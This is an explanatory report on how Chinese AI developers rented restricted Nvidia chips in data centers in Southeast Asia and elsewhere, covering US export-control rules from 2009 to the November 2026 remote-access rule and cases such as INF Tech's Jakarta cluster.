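# Data-center hubs in neutral countries as substitutes for restricted access to AI chips: Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Central Asia

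## What is a neutral data-center hub, and what did US law leave open there?

A data-center hub is a country or region whose data centers sell large amounts of computing power to customers abroad. Hubs became a foreign policy issue after October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of the most advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China. Chinese companies that could no longer import the chips could still rent them over the internet from data centers in countries that accepted them as customers. Southeast Asia became the main place where they rented chips. The Gulf states and Central Asia also want data centers with these chips, but it is unclear whether they could serve the same customers.

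For most of this period the rentals were lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, regulated where a chip went and who received it. It did not regulate who used the chip remotely until November 19, 2026, when a new rule began requiring licenses for large-scale remote access. The customers at issue are restricted users, meaning companies or bodies that may not freely import advanced AI chips because of where they or their ultimate parents are headquartered.

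### Owning a chip, housing it and renting it

Advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and GB300, perform huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel and are used mainly to train and run AI models. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a developer first designs a model's structure and writes it into code, but the model's output is close to meaningless until it is trained. Training feeds large quantities of data through the model while an optimization algorithm scores the output and adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, to improve it. The largest models need large clusters of chips working together, and over a decade leading developers increased the computing power used for their biggest models by many orders of magnitude. Running a finished model to answer requests, known as inference, needs the same kind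 of hardware.

US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips, so a thousand H200s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

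A data-center operator that rents out chips buys servers containing them, installs the servers in a building with enough power and cooling, links them with a fast network and sells time on them. The customer logs in over the internet, uploads code and data, runs the job and downloads the result, which for a training run is a file of model weights. The chips stay in the data center throughout. The customer's distance from them hardly matters for most purposes. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, judges rented computing power more than sufficient for training frontier models and for intelligence analysis, but makes an exception for uses such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, which need the chip nearby.

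A company that wants computing power abroad can build its own data center and fill it with its own chips. It can also put its chips in someone else's building, an arrangement called co-location, in which the landlord supplies space, power and cooling and the company still owns the servers. Or it can rent computing power from an operator that owns the chips. An engineer in Shanghai might not notice the difference, since all three involve logging in to a distant machine. Export law treats them very differently, because a customer who only rents never receives a chip. Below, "remote access" means this rental arrangement, in which a customer uses a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip.

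### What "neutral" means, and what it doesn't

A neutral jurisdiction is a country that is not under a US embargo and does not apply the US controls to its own customers. The term describes the law a customer faces there, and a country can fit it without being diplomatically neutral in the way Switzerland is. Thailand is a US treaty ally, the Gulf states host US forces, and Kazakhstan belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia.

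Neutral hubs are still subject to American law. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, cover the first shipment of a chip out of the United States, any later shipment from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") and a change of hands within one country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover chips made abroad with US technology, which matters because Nvidia's chips come largely from Taiwan. A Malaysian operator that quietly sells its H100s to a buyer in Shenzhen violates US law, a practice the trade calls diversion, but until November 2026 renting those chips to the same buyer was ordinary business.

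Restricted users did not strictly need a foreign hub, because, as Tan points out, they could also legally rent from data centers inside the United States. BIS had even fewer tools to restrict those rentals, because selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent is foreign. Tan suggests that Chinese companies still went to third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders, so they may have chosen foreign hubs partly to avoid US surveillance. This is a guess, and Tan concedes that information about rentals inside the United States is scarce.

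### A letter from 2009

The legal basis for all this was a four-page letter from BIS (2009). In October 2008 a company had asked how the export rules applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing, then fairly new, in which customers ran programs on a provider's machines and the provider could not see what the programs were. BIS reasoned that an export requires somebody to ship or transmit a commodity, software or technology. A provider of computing capacity sends the user none of these, so the service falls outside the EAR, and the provider therefore has no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

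US law still set some limits. A US person needed a license to provide any service, even one outside the EAR, if they knew or were aware of a high probability that it would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. A provider that sent a customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals was exporting them. Treasury sanctions could apply separately. But a provider renting machines to a commercial developer, with no sign of a weapons program, faced little risk under any of these rules.

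The letter also dealt with a rule against remote access that long predated the AI controls. Some computers had gone abroad under a license exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, whether physically or "computationally". BIS dropped this bar for clouds as impractical, because a cloud spreads a job over many machines and nobody can tell which one a given user has reached.

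Five years later, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use on a remote server, sending in data and getting processed data back without downloading the software. Neither letter addressed the training of AI models. The 2009 letter was a narrow basis for the trade that later relied on it, because BIS was answering one company on the facts that company had supplied, and warned that different facts might bring different obligations.

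### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS imposed license requirements, aimed at China, on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. BIS (2023) says the purpose was to slow China's military modernization and its surveillance capabilities. The agency soon extended the controls to Macau because, the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported, Macau is a special administrative region of China and controlled items could be diverted through it. This is why US rules on chips nearly always name Macau separately.

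BIS issued the next round of controls in October 2023, and they took effect on November 17. The 2022 controls on chips had been aimed at China and Macau. The new ones used the Country Groups, lists in the EAR that sort foreign countries by the kind of concern they raise. They required a license for chips going to any country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, two lists of closer partners. D:1 covers countries of national-security concern, D:4 covers countries of concern over missile technology, and D:5 covers arms-embargoed countries, including China and, for export-control purposes, Hong Kong. A country can be in several groups.

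BIS can approve exports that require a license, so how it reviews applications matters as much as the requirement itself. The 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for countries in D:1 and D:4, so an exporter could expect a license unless something was wrong. It set a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and for buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters were in those places.

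That last provision belongs to the headquarters test, perhaps the most important part of the rule for foreign hubs. The test treats a company according to where it or its ultimate parent is based, regardless of where its office or data center is. BIS required a license for advanced computing items going to countries outside the three groups whenever the items were "for an entity" based in one of the listed places. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counted as Chinese. BIS's later *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* cited credible public reports of Chinese companies using foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips.

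In October 2024 BIS added a faster way for data centers in countries that needed licenses to receive controlled chips. An operator that accepted security conditions could become a "validated end user" and qualify for it. But the rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 did not withdraw the 2009 letter, so the Singapore subsidiary that could not buy a server without a license could still rent one from another company in Singapore.

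### The rule that never applied

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send advanced chips to any country. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply. The rule made exceptions for a short list of favored destinations, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, but the list included no country in Southeast Asia, the Gulf or Central Asia.

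According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, one clause of the rule required certain buyers in favored destinations to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside those destinations, including by selling access to them as "infrastructure as a service" (renting out raw computing power). Above an aggregate TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H200s, BIS required the certificate before the first shipment. The clause would have constrained remote access, though indirectly.

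On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents released with the announcement, on chips used to train AI models, the prevention of diversion, and China's own advanced chips.

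A year after the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Another firm, Pillsbury, said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the department's press release was a rule. For a year and a half, the printed regulations required a license to ship H100s to Malaysia, but the agency in charge of them did not require one.

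### China gets a door, its subsidiaries do not

In January 2026, the US loosened its policy toward China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China or Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip needed a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X met these requirements, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeded both limits.

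The conditions required the exporter to show that American customers would face no delay, and that the total computing power of a given chip sent to China and Macau was no more than half of what US customers had received. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test at least a sample of every shipment.

Other conditions dealt with remote users directly. The buyer had to run know-your-customer checks, which verify the identity of a customer and its owner, to keep military users and other prohibited parties from logging in remotely. The exporter had to give BIS a list of intended remote users located in, or ultimately based in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A buyer that rented out the chips needed permission from BIS to give model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the license.

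By early 2026, BIS had written conditions on remote access for data centers in China. But an operator in Malaysia that had bought far more powerful chips without a license did not have to give anyone a list of its remote customers.

The rule also kept the presumption of denial for companies headquartered in China that wanted chips anywhere outside China. A Shanghai developer could apply for H200s at home and have the application judged on its merits, but its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur could expect a refusal for the same chips. Both could expect a refusal for the B200. A Chinese company that wanted the best hardware, or wanted to work abroad at all, therefore had a strong reason to rent chips rather than buy them.

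The Diffusion Rule had moved most of the headquarters test from its old section of the regulations into the new worldwide license requirement, so exporters asked whether the test still applied if BIS was not enforcing that requirement. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, said that the test had applied continuously since November 17, 2023. The non-enforcement policy covered only shipments of chips for companies that were neither based in D:5 or Macau nor ultimately owned by a company based there. On June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the test also covered products containing the chips, which in practice means servers. Bona fide data-center operators could keep using and servicing the hardware they already had until further notice.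 BIS did not change its position on renting.

### The gap, route by route

Take a Shanghai developer that wanted the use of 2,000 B200s in the summer of 2026.

It could try to import them, but that needed a license, which would almost certainly be denied because the B200 was too powerful for case-by-case review. It could have a subsidiary in Singapore buy them. Singapore was an allowed destination, but the headquarters test still required a license, again with a presumption of denial. Buying the servers and placing them in a Malaysian landlord's building would not help either, because the test depends on who the chips are for, regardless of the landlord's nationality.

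Now suppose a Malaysian company with a Malaysian parent bought the 2,000 chips, installed them and sold the computing time to the developer in Shanghai. In practice, the purchase needed no license. Only data crossed a border when the company sold the computing time, so under the 2009 reasoning there was no export to license, and the company did not have to ask where its customer came from. The chips might sit in the same building where the developer had hoped to put its own, but the Malaysian company would be the buyer.

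*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, likewise concludes from the letters of 2009 and 2014 that US controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to places where exporting the chips themselves would need a license. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, partly supports this reading. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not already cover remote access.

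The headquarters test was not always clear, because it applied to chips "for" a restricted company, and "for" can be read narrowly or broadly. If an operator orders a cluster to one Chinese customer's specification, and that customer has reserved all of it for years, the chips could be considered "for" either of them. The 2009 letter dealt with a shared pool of machines whose provider knew little about its users, which is quite different from a dedicated cluster with a single tenant. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) warns that the November rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies. Ordinary rental before November 2026 can thus fairly be called lawful, but it is less safe to assume that every contract described as rental was.

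Tan suggests that Washington may have left the gap open for so long deliberately, because rental let the United States see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American technology and left Washington with a threat it could use later. That may be right, but failure to act is weak evidence of a plan. Congress was also slow. The Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the definition of an export, passed the House and then stalled in the Senate before the House passed a revised version.

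### Three types of hub

Since the law followed the chip and its buyer, the hubs differed mainly in how an operator got its chips in the first place.

| Region | How an advanced AI chip could lawfully reach a local operator, from November 2023 to October 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand | No destination license in practice. A license only if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in D:5 or Macau | Open hub |
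| The Gulf states | Destination license for every buyer, under the controls that the 2023 rule extended to D:1 and D:4 | Licensed hub |
| Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan | Destination license for every buyer, under the same extension | Candidate hub |

The first row rests on a strong inference. The November 2026 rule adds a destination license for these four countries and for Brazil, which BIS describes as additional to the license requirements already in force. Morrison Foerster also distinguishes the older requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the rule restores, from the new ones for the five added countries. For the Gulf row, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in the summer of 2026 that BIS had eased controls on exports to the United Arab Emirates, so the country may have ended the period under looser controls than its neighbors.

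An open hub sells computing power on a large scale, and chips could enter it without a destination license. A licensed hub sells on a similar scale, but its chips came in under US licenses. A candidate hub faces the same license requirement but does not yet sell computing power to foreigners on a large scale. Licensed and candidate hubs therefore differ in capacity, which can change quickly.

The US had more control over licensed hubs than open ones because BIS can attach conditions to an export license, including limits on who may use the chips afterwards. According to Tan, BIS had historically not used this power to restrict remote access at foreign data centers. It could have done so in the Gulf and Central Asia, where every lawful shipment required a license, but not in Malaysia, where local operators could buy chips without one. Washington could therefore close a licensed hub to Chinese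 tenants one license at a time under existing regulations, but needed a new rule to close an open hub to them.

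## How does a company use chips it is not allowed to import?

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that wanted chips it could not import needed another company to buy them. The buyer, often a telecoms operator or data-center business in Southeast Asia, owned and operated the servers. The Chinese company leased them, sent its data, ran the training job remotely and brought the finished model back to China. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced two such arrangements in unusual detail, one in Indonesia and one in Malaysia.

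### From California to Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Its founder, Qi Yuan, also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's November 2025 investigation, describes how INF got access to 32 racks of Nvidia GB200 servers in Jakarta. Each rack holds 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for a total of 2,304. The racks cost about $100 million, or roughly $43,000 per chip, including the surrounding hardware.

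Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold the finished racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Indonesia's second-largest mobile telecoms company. Indosat already had a relationship with Nvidia. Its Qatari shareholder Ooredoo says in Fortune's *Qatar Ooredoo Nvidia Nokia unveil multi billion dollar AI compute platform* (2026) that Indosat became Nvidia's first cloud partner in Indonesia. Aivres also found the tenant, INF, and Indosat went ahead with the purchase only after INF had signed up. Representatives of Fudan University reportedly joined the talks, but INF signed the contract.

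Aivres and Indosat made their deal in mid-2024, according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* (2025), and Indosat was still setting up the servers in October 2025, so more than a year passed before INF could train anything on them. Having a tenant first made the purchase much safer for Indosat, which was spending $100 million on hardware that newer chips would soon outclass. Tan reports that Chinese customers have also reserved much of the computing power planned for Southeast Asia, in contracts of five to seven years.

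### What each company could lawfully do

Nvidia could sell to Aivres without a license because both companies operate in the United States. Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, owned 33% of Aivres, according to Asia Times, which cited the Journal. Inspur has been on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, since March 2023. BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries to the list in March 2025 but left Aivres off. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a listed firm, but Aivres was below that threshold by the Journal's figure. The US then suspended the extension as part of a one-year truce with China.

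Aivres could ship the racks to Jakarta, since Indonesia was an open hub. But it could not legally act as Inspur's purchasing agent, because US law bars any company, anywhere, from buying restricted American technology on behalf of a blacklisted one, as IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) notes in its account of a New York Times investigation. The Times found that Aivres was Inspur's old California operation under a new name, with the same offices and staff, and called it a subsidiary. It also found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Federal officials had begun to look into the business, with no known result. The question extends beyond this deal, since CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that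 at least two of Nvidia's California customers have Chinese owners.

Indosat's main shareholder is Qatari, so it did not count as Chinese under the headquarters test and could buy the racks and rent them to any customer it chose. Its chief executive, Vikram Sinha, told the Journal that Chinese customers go through the same checks as American ones.

INF could lease the computing power, but buying the racks, even for installation in Jakarta, would have required a license that BIS would presumably have refused. Sinha said INF never gets physical access to the chips. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal as long as INF did no work on military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and INF says it does no military research. INF, Indosat and Fudan were not on the Entity List.

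BIS could still have argued that these racks were "for" INF under the headquarters test, because Indosat bought them only after the Chinese company had agreed to use them. The lawyers who spoke to the Journal evidently took "for" to refer to the buyer.

The AI Diffusion Rule might not have stopped the deal. It required a license for Indonesia, but BIS might have granted one, perhaps with conditions on tenants. Tom's Hardware says the rule would have stopped the deal, but Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, made a narrower claim that fits the rule better. She said in PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* that the rule would have let the government examine the customers as well as the exporter. Without the rule, Kendler said, companies had to do their own checking.

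### Other buyers

Cloud providers and private investors also rent out servers, as telecoms companies do. The Information reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies servers with Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, as were many smaller cloud providers in the United States, Europe and Asia. Private investors pooled money to buy servers and leased them out. In an early case from 2024, which NDTV reported citing the Journal, a former bitcoin miner named Derek Aw raised money in Dubai and the United States for more than 300 servers with H100 chips. His company installed them in Brisbane in June, and three weeks later a customer in Beijing was using them.

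That is far quicker than INF's year of waiting, and the supply of the newest chips probably explains the difference. Companies can transfer a lease on installed servers even faster. In 2025, a Beijing technology firm took over 200 servers that a Malaysian data center had set aside for an American cloud company.

### Eighty terabytes in four suitcases

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The engineers' employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. Such servers usually contain eight chips each, so the developer probably had about 2,400, close to INF's total.

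Accounts of the trip disagree about the amount of data. Huang and Lin wrote that "the drives contained 80 terabytes", which most naturally means all 60 drives together, or about 1.3 terabytes on each. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* put 80 terabytes on every drive, for a total of 4.8 petabytes. That cannot be right, because the largest hard drives on sale at the time held less than 40 terabytes. The drives could have held 80 terabytes per engineer, but nothing in Huang and Lin's wording suggests that reading.

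Sending the 80 terabytes over a network instead of flying them out would have taken about 7.4 days at one gigabit (one billion bits) per second, since 80 terabytes is 640 trillion bits and would take 640,000 seconds to send. The table gives the times for other speeds, and for sending back 500 gigabytes, roughly what the engineers brought home.

| Sustained speed | 80 terabytes of training data | 500 gigabytes of results |
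|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 74 days | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 7.4 days | 67 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 18 hours | 7 minutes |

The developer's engineers thought an internet transfer could take months, which implies a sustained speed closer to 100 megabits per second than to a gigabit. At that speed, carrying the data on hard drives in suitcases is much faster. Compared with a fast dedicated line, suitcases would have saved a few days at most, so a government that searched luggage for hard drives would have slowed this practice without stopping it.

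Before the flight, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left the country.

### A new tenant on paper

The developer had already rented at the same data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year Nvidia and its vendors began to audit the end users of their chips more strictly, and the data center's operator asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Both sides thought a Malaysian tenant might attract less scrutiny.

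The developer rented in the same Malaysian data center before and after its contract moved from Singapore to Malaysia, and no chip had to cross a border. A count of tenants by nationality would have shown a Singaporean company leaving and a Malaysian one arriving, which could be mistaken for a shift of business between the countries.

The new company also made no difference under US law, because either company could rent the servers and neither could have bought them without a license. It did change how easily an auditor could see who the customer was.

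The engineers also split the drives among four suitcases in 2025 to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, after carrying them in one piece of luggage in 2024. People who believe they are acting lawfully can still take such precautions when they expect the rules to change or their suppliers to lose patience. The Trump administration gave them some reason to expect this in May 2025, when it warned American companies to take steps to keep customers from training Chinese AI models on US chips. The Journal saw no apparent violation of the law, but after its story appeared in June, Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

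### Why this is not chip smuggling

The engineers carried their employer's own data, although Tom's Hardware described them as smuggling. Chip smuggling means moving the processors themselves to a buyer who is not allowed to have them, usually with false papers or a false destination. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. INF's racks alone cost seven times that, although C4ADS could count only the shipments it found, and the true total is surely higher.

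Press accounts often confuse shipping servers to China with letting Chinese customers use them remotely. PC Gamer wrote that INF's servers arrived in China, when they were in Jakarta. IANS wrote that Aivres's exports went on from Southeast Asia to China, while Asia Times, summarizing the same New York Times investigation, said Chinese customers ended up using the servers. Before November 2026, serving a customer in Shanghai from a server in Jakarta was lawful, but sending that server to China was a crime.

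People in the industry told Huang and Lin that smuggling had become harder by mid-2025, partly because of American pressure and partly because Southeast Asian authorities were cracking down on shipments through the region. This pushed Chinese developers toward renting.

### Running the job and bringing the model home

Once the data are in place, the customer's engineers copy their training program onto the cluster and start it over an encrypted connection. The program divides the work among the chips, which continually exchange results as the model's weights change. This traffic is enormous, but it stays inside the building. The customer needs to receive only a little information, such as a log showing whether the model's error rate is falling. The program periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. If a chip breaks, the operator's technicians replace it, and the customer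 loses some hours of work instead of the whole run.

The customer can do all of this without visiting the data center. The engineers in Malaysia did visit and loaded the data themselves, but legally they were still tenants.

The operator usually knows who signed the contract and how much computing power the tenant uses, but it may know little else. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly for privacy, though they have the technical means. That makes the lawyers' condition in the INF case hard to check from outside. A model for drug discovery and a model for weapons research could look much the same to an operator that sees only that the chips are in use.

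The output of this work is small compared with the input. The engineers in Malaysia brought home several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive. US rules restricted shipments of chips but did not stop the finished model from entering China. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-center company GDS, told Asia Times that in China "you can export your data to train your model" and then import it back.

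Wojtaszek also sits on the board of DayOne, which runs data centers across Southeast Asia, and so has an interest in making the practice sound unstoppable. But the description of the procedure is accurate.

### Which work travels

Training suits this arrangement because the data go in once, the job runs for days or weeks, and the model comes out at the end. Other batch jobs (large tasks that nobody is waiting on) suit it for the same reason. For example, a developer can have a cluster in Jakarta label a million images or generate practice problems for another model overnight. Work that depends on constant changes to the data is harder to do this way, at least for a team that carries its data in suitcases. The Malaysian trip took eight weeks of preparation because the team could not fix problems later.

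Serving a finished model to users in China is harder from abroad, partly because of distance. Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers per second, and Jakarta is about 4,400 kilometers from Shanghai, so a question and its answer take at least 44 milliseconds in total to travel between them. Real cables follow longer routes, and congestion adds more delay. A chatbot user would hardly notice, but the delay matters more for a payment system that must detect fraud before a sale goes through, or a video app that queries several models before choosing the next clip.

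For users outside China, a foreign data center may be the better location anyway. Chinese technology companies were using data centers in Southeast Asia to serve overseas customers as well as to train models, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a November 2025 Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. They were increasingly using Chinese-made chips for inference, a growing share of AI work, but most still preferred Nvidia chips for training.

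### China's limits on data and foreign chips

Two Chinese laws from 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, also set conditions on sending important data and personal information abroad, and some transfers need a government security review. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that the big technology companies may not move private data out of the country. If a Chinese client wants a model adapted to its own records, that training has to happen in China.

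The data rules constrain a company like INF because banks and hospitals hold the kind of records that are hardest to export. INF could train a general model in Jakarta on public or purchased data, bring the weights back to China, and adapt the model to a client's records on whatever chips it has there. The second stage needs much less computing power than the first, so the rules complicate training offshore more than they block it. They are a bigger obstacle for a developer whose main training data are private.

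Beijing also restricts the use of foreign chips as part of its campaign for domestic ones. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say*, 2025). After Washington announced in December that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Chinese authorities asked the major technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company. Regulators then blocked it from using them in new data centers, according to Liu's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*.

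This pressure could eventually shrink the offshore trade if it leads to domestic chips and software good enough for Chinese developers to train models at home. DeepSeek, which makes capable models at low cost, was already training in China in late 2025. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans, and a team of Huawei engineers worked at its headquarters on the next generation of Chinese AI chips. But the measures reported so far appear to concern data centers inside China, and a company that is not allowed to install Nvidia chips at home has one more reason to rent them abroad. Asia Times drew that conclusion in early 2026 and named Singapore and the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor as the places where Chinese firms were looking.

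## Why did Southeast Asia become the main hub, and who uses it?

In 2019 Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers, which were using 7% of the country's electricity and a great deal of water, according to Fortune (2025). Singapore imports both. Developers who wanted to stay close built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, less than a kilometer away at the narrowest point, often on old rubber and palm-oil plantations. The region's biggest cluster of data centers therefore began growing about three years before the United States restricted chip exports to China.

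### From a pause to a boom

Singapore's pause on new data centers ended in 2022, according to the law firm Mallesons. Since then the government has approved them in small batches and on strict terms. In August 2026 it awarded 50 megawatts each to four operators: Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and STT GDC. At least half of their electricity must come from green sources, and a building may draw no more than 1.25 times the power its computers use. Huxiu's *柔佛数据中心在运容量亚太第一，承接新加坡溢出需求* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compares these 200 megawatts with the 2,486 megawatts then planned in Johor. The rating agency Fitch judged the award far smaller than the capacity applicants had requested.

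The industry measures data centers in megawatts because electricity limits how many computers they can hold. One megawatt runs seven or eight racks like INF Tech's in Jakarta, or about 550 Blackwell chips.

In 2024 Malaysia had 54 data centers with a total capacity of 504.9 megawatts, nearly double the capacity of 2021, according to figures from the trade association PIKOM in The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025). The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield recorded an 80% rise in the first half of 2024 alone, mostly in Johor. Kelly (2024), reporting for the firm, attributed the rise to demand spilling over from Singapore and to how quickly developers could build. In 2025 Johor's operating capacity grew by another 53%, while Singapore's and Hong Kong's grew by 6 to 8%, according to figures from the property firm CBRE in PRC Magazine's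 *APAC Data Centre Investment Hits Record US$11.6 Billion*. These firms count differently, so their figures do not form a single series, but they agree that Johor grew extremely fast.

### Land, power and speed

Industrial land costs $600 to $900 per square foot in Singapore and $17 to $33 in Johor, according to Huxiu. In spring 2026, DayOne, one of the region's largest operators, paid $98 million for 65 acres in Johor. At Singapore's prices, the same area would have cost at least $1.7 billion. Electricity costs 18 to 28 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Singapore and 10 to 12 cents in Johor.

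For an AI cluster, though, the saving on power is small compared with the price of the hardware. Taking the middle of each range, a data center in Johor saves about $1 million a year for every megawatt it uses around the clock. The racks that one megawatt can run cost about $24 million, at the price Indosat paid for INF's racks. A company would be unlikely to move abroad to save 4% of that price each year if it couldn't also get the chips there.

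How soon a data center gets power may matter more. Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, set up a fast track that cut the time to connect a data center to the grid from 36 months to as little as 12, and 33 projects had used it by March 2026. Operators with Chinese roots also finish a campus in 8 to 12 months, compared with 24 to 36 for Western competitors, because they assemble much of the equipment in factories and install it on site. An operator that saves two years this way can rent out its chips while that generation is still in demand.

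Johor is also close to the people it serves and to undersea cables. Many of the region's cables land in Singapore, and a signal takes less than 5 milliseconds to travel between there and Johor's main data-center district. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds, a little over half the minimum between Jakarta and Shanghai. Analysts whom The Star consulted in 2025 also cited Malaysia's stable relations with China, cheap electricity, and access to chips that Chinese companies could not get at home.

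### What the chips explain

Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were all open hubs, where advanced AI chips could arrive without a US destination license. Johor grew much larger than Jakarta, helped by its proximity to Singapore and its fast grid connections. Cheaper power was not the reason, since Indonesia has the cheapest electricity of the four countries, at 6 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

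The chips help explain why so many of the customers are Chinese. China had plenty of data centers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts its capacity at more than 24 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts), against about 15 gigawatts for the rest of Asia-Pacific. The builders who work so fast in Johor learned to do so in China. A Chinese company could have found floor space and electricity at home, close to its engineers and its data, but it could not buy a B200 there.

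Nvidia's sales also suggest that many chips went to the region. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that sales billed to Singapore grew more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025 and came to make up nearly a quarter of the company's quarterly revenue. But billing records don't show where the servers ended up, because a company with its regional headquarters in Singapore can pay for machines that are shipped directly to Johor or to another continent.

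### Four hubs compared

The first two columns below come from Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026). The third comes from Cushman & Wakefield's count for mid-2026, reported in *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (Foo, 2026).

| City or state | Operating in 2025 (megawatts) | Forecast for 2026 (megawatts) | Under construction, mid-2026 (megawatts) |
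|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,110 | 1,126 | Under 90 |
| Johor | 872 | 1,152 | 602 |
| Jakarta | 294 | 489 | 395 |
| Bangkok | 122 | 216 | 859 |

Cushman & Wakefield counted 2,382 megawatts of data-center capacity under construction in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Bangkok and Jakarta account for all but 89 of them, so Singapore has at most 89.

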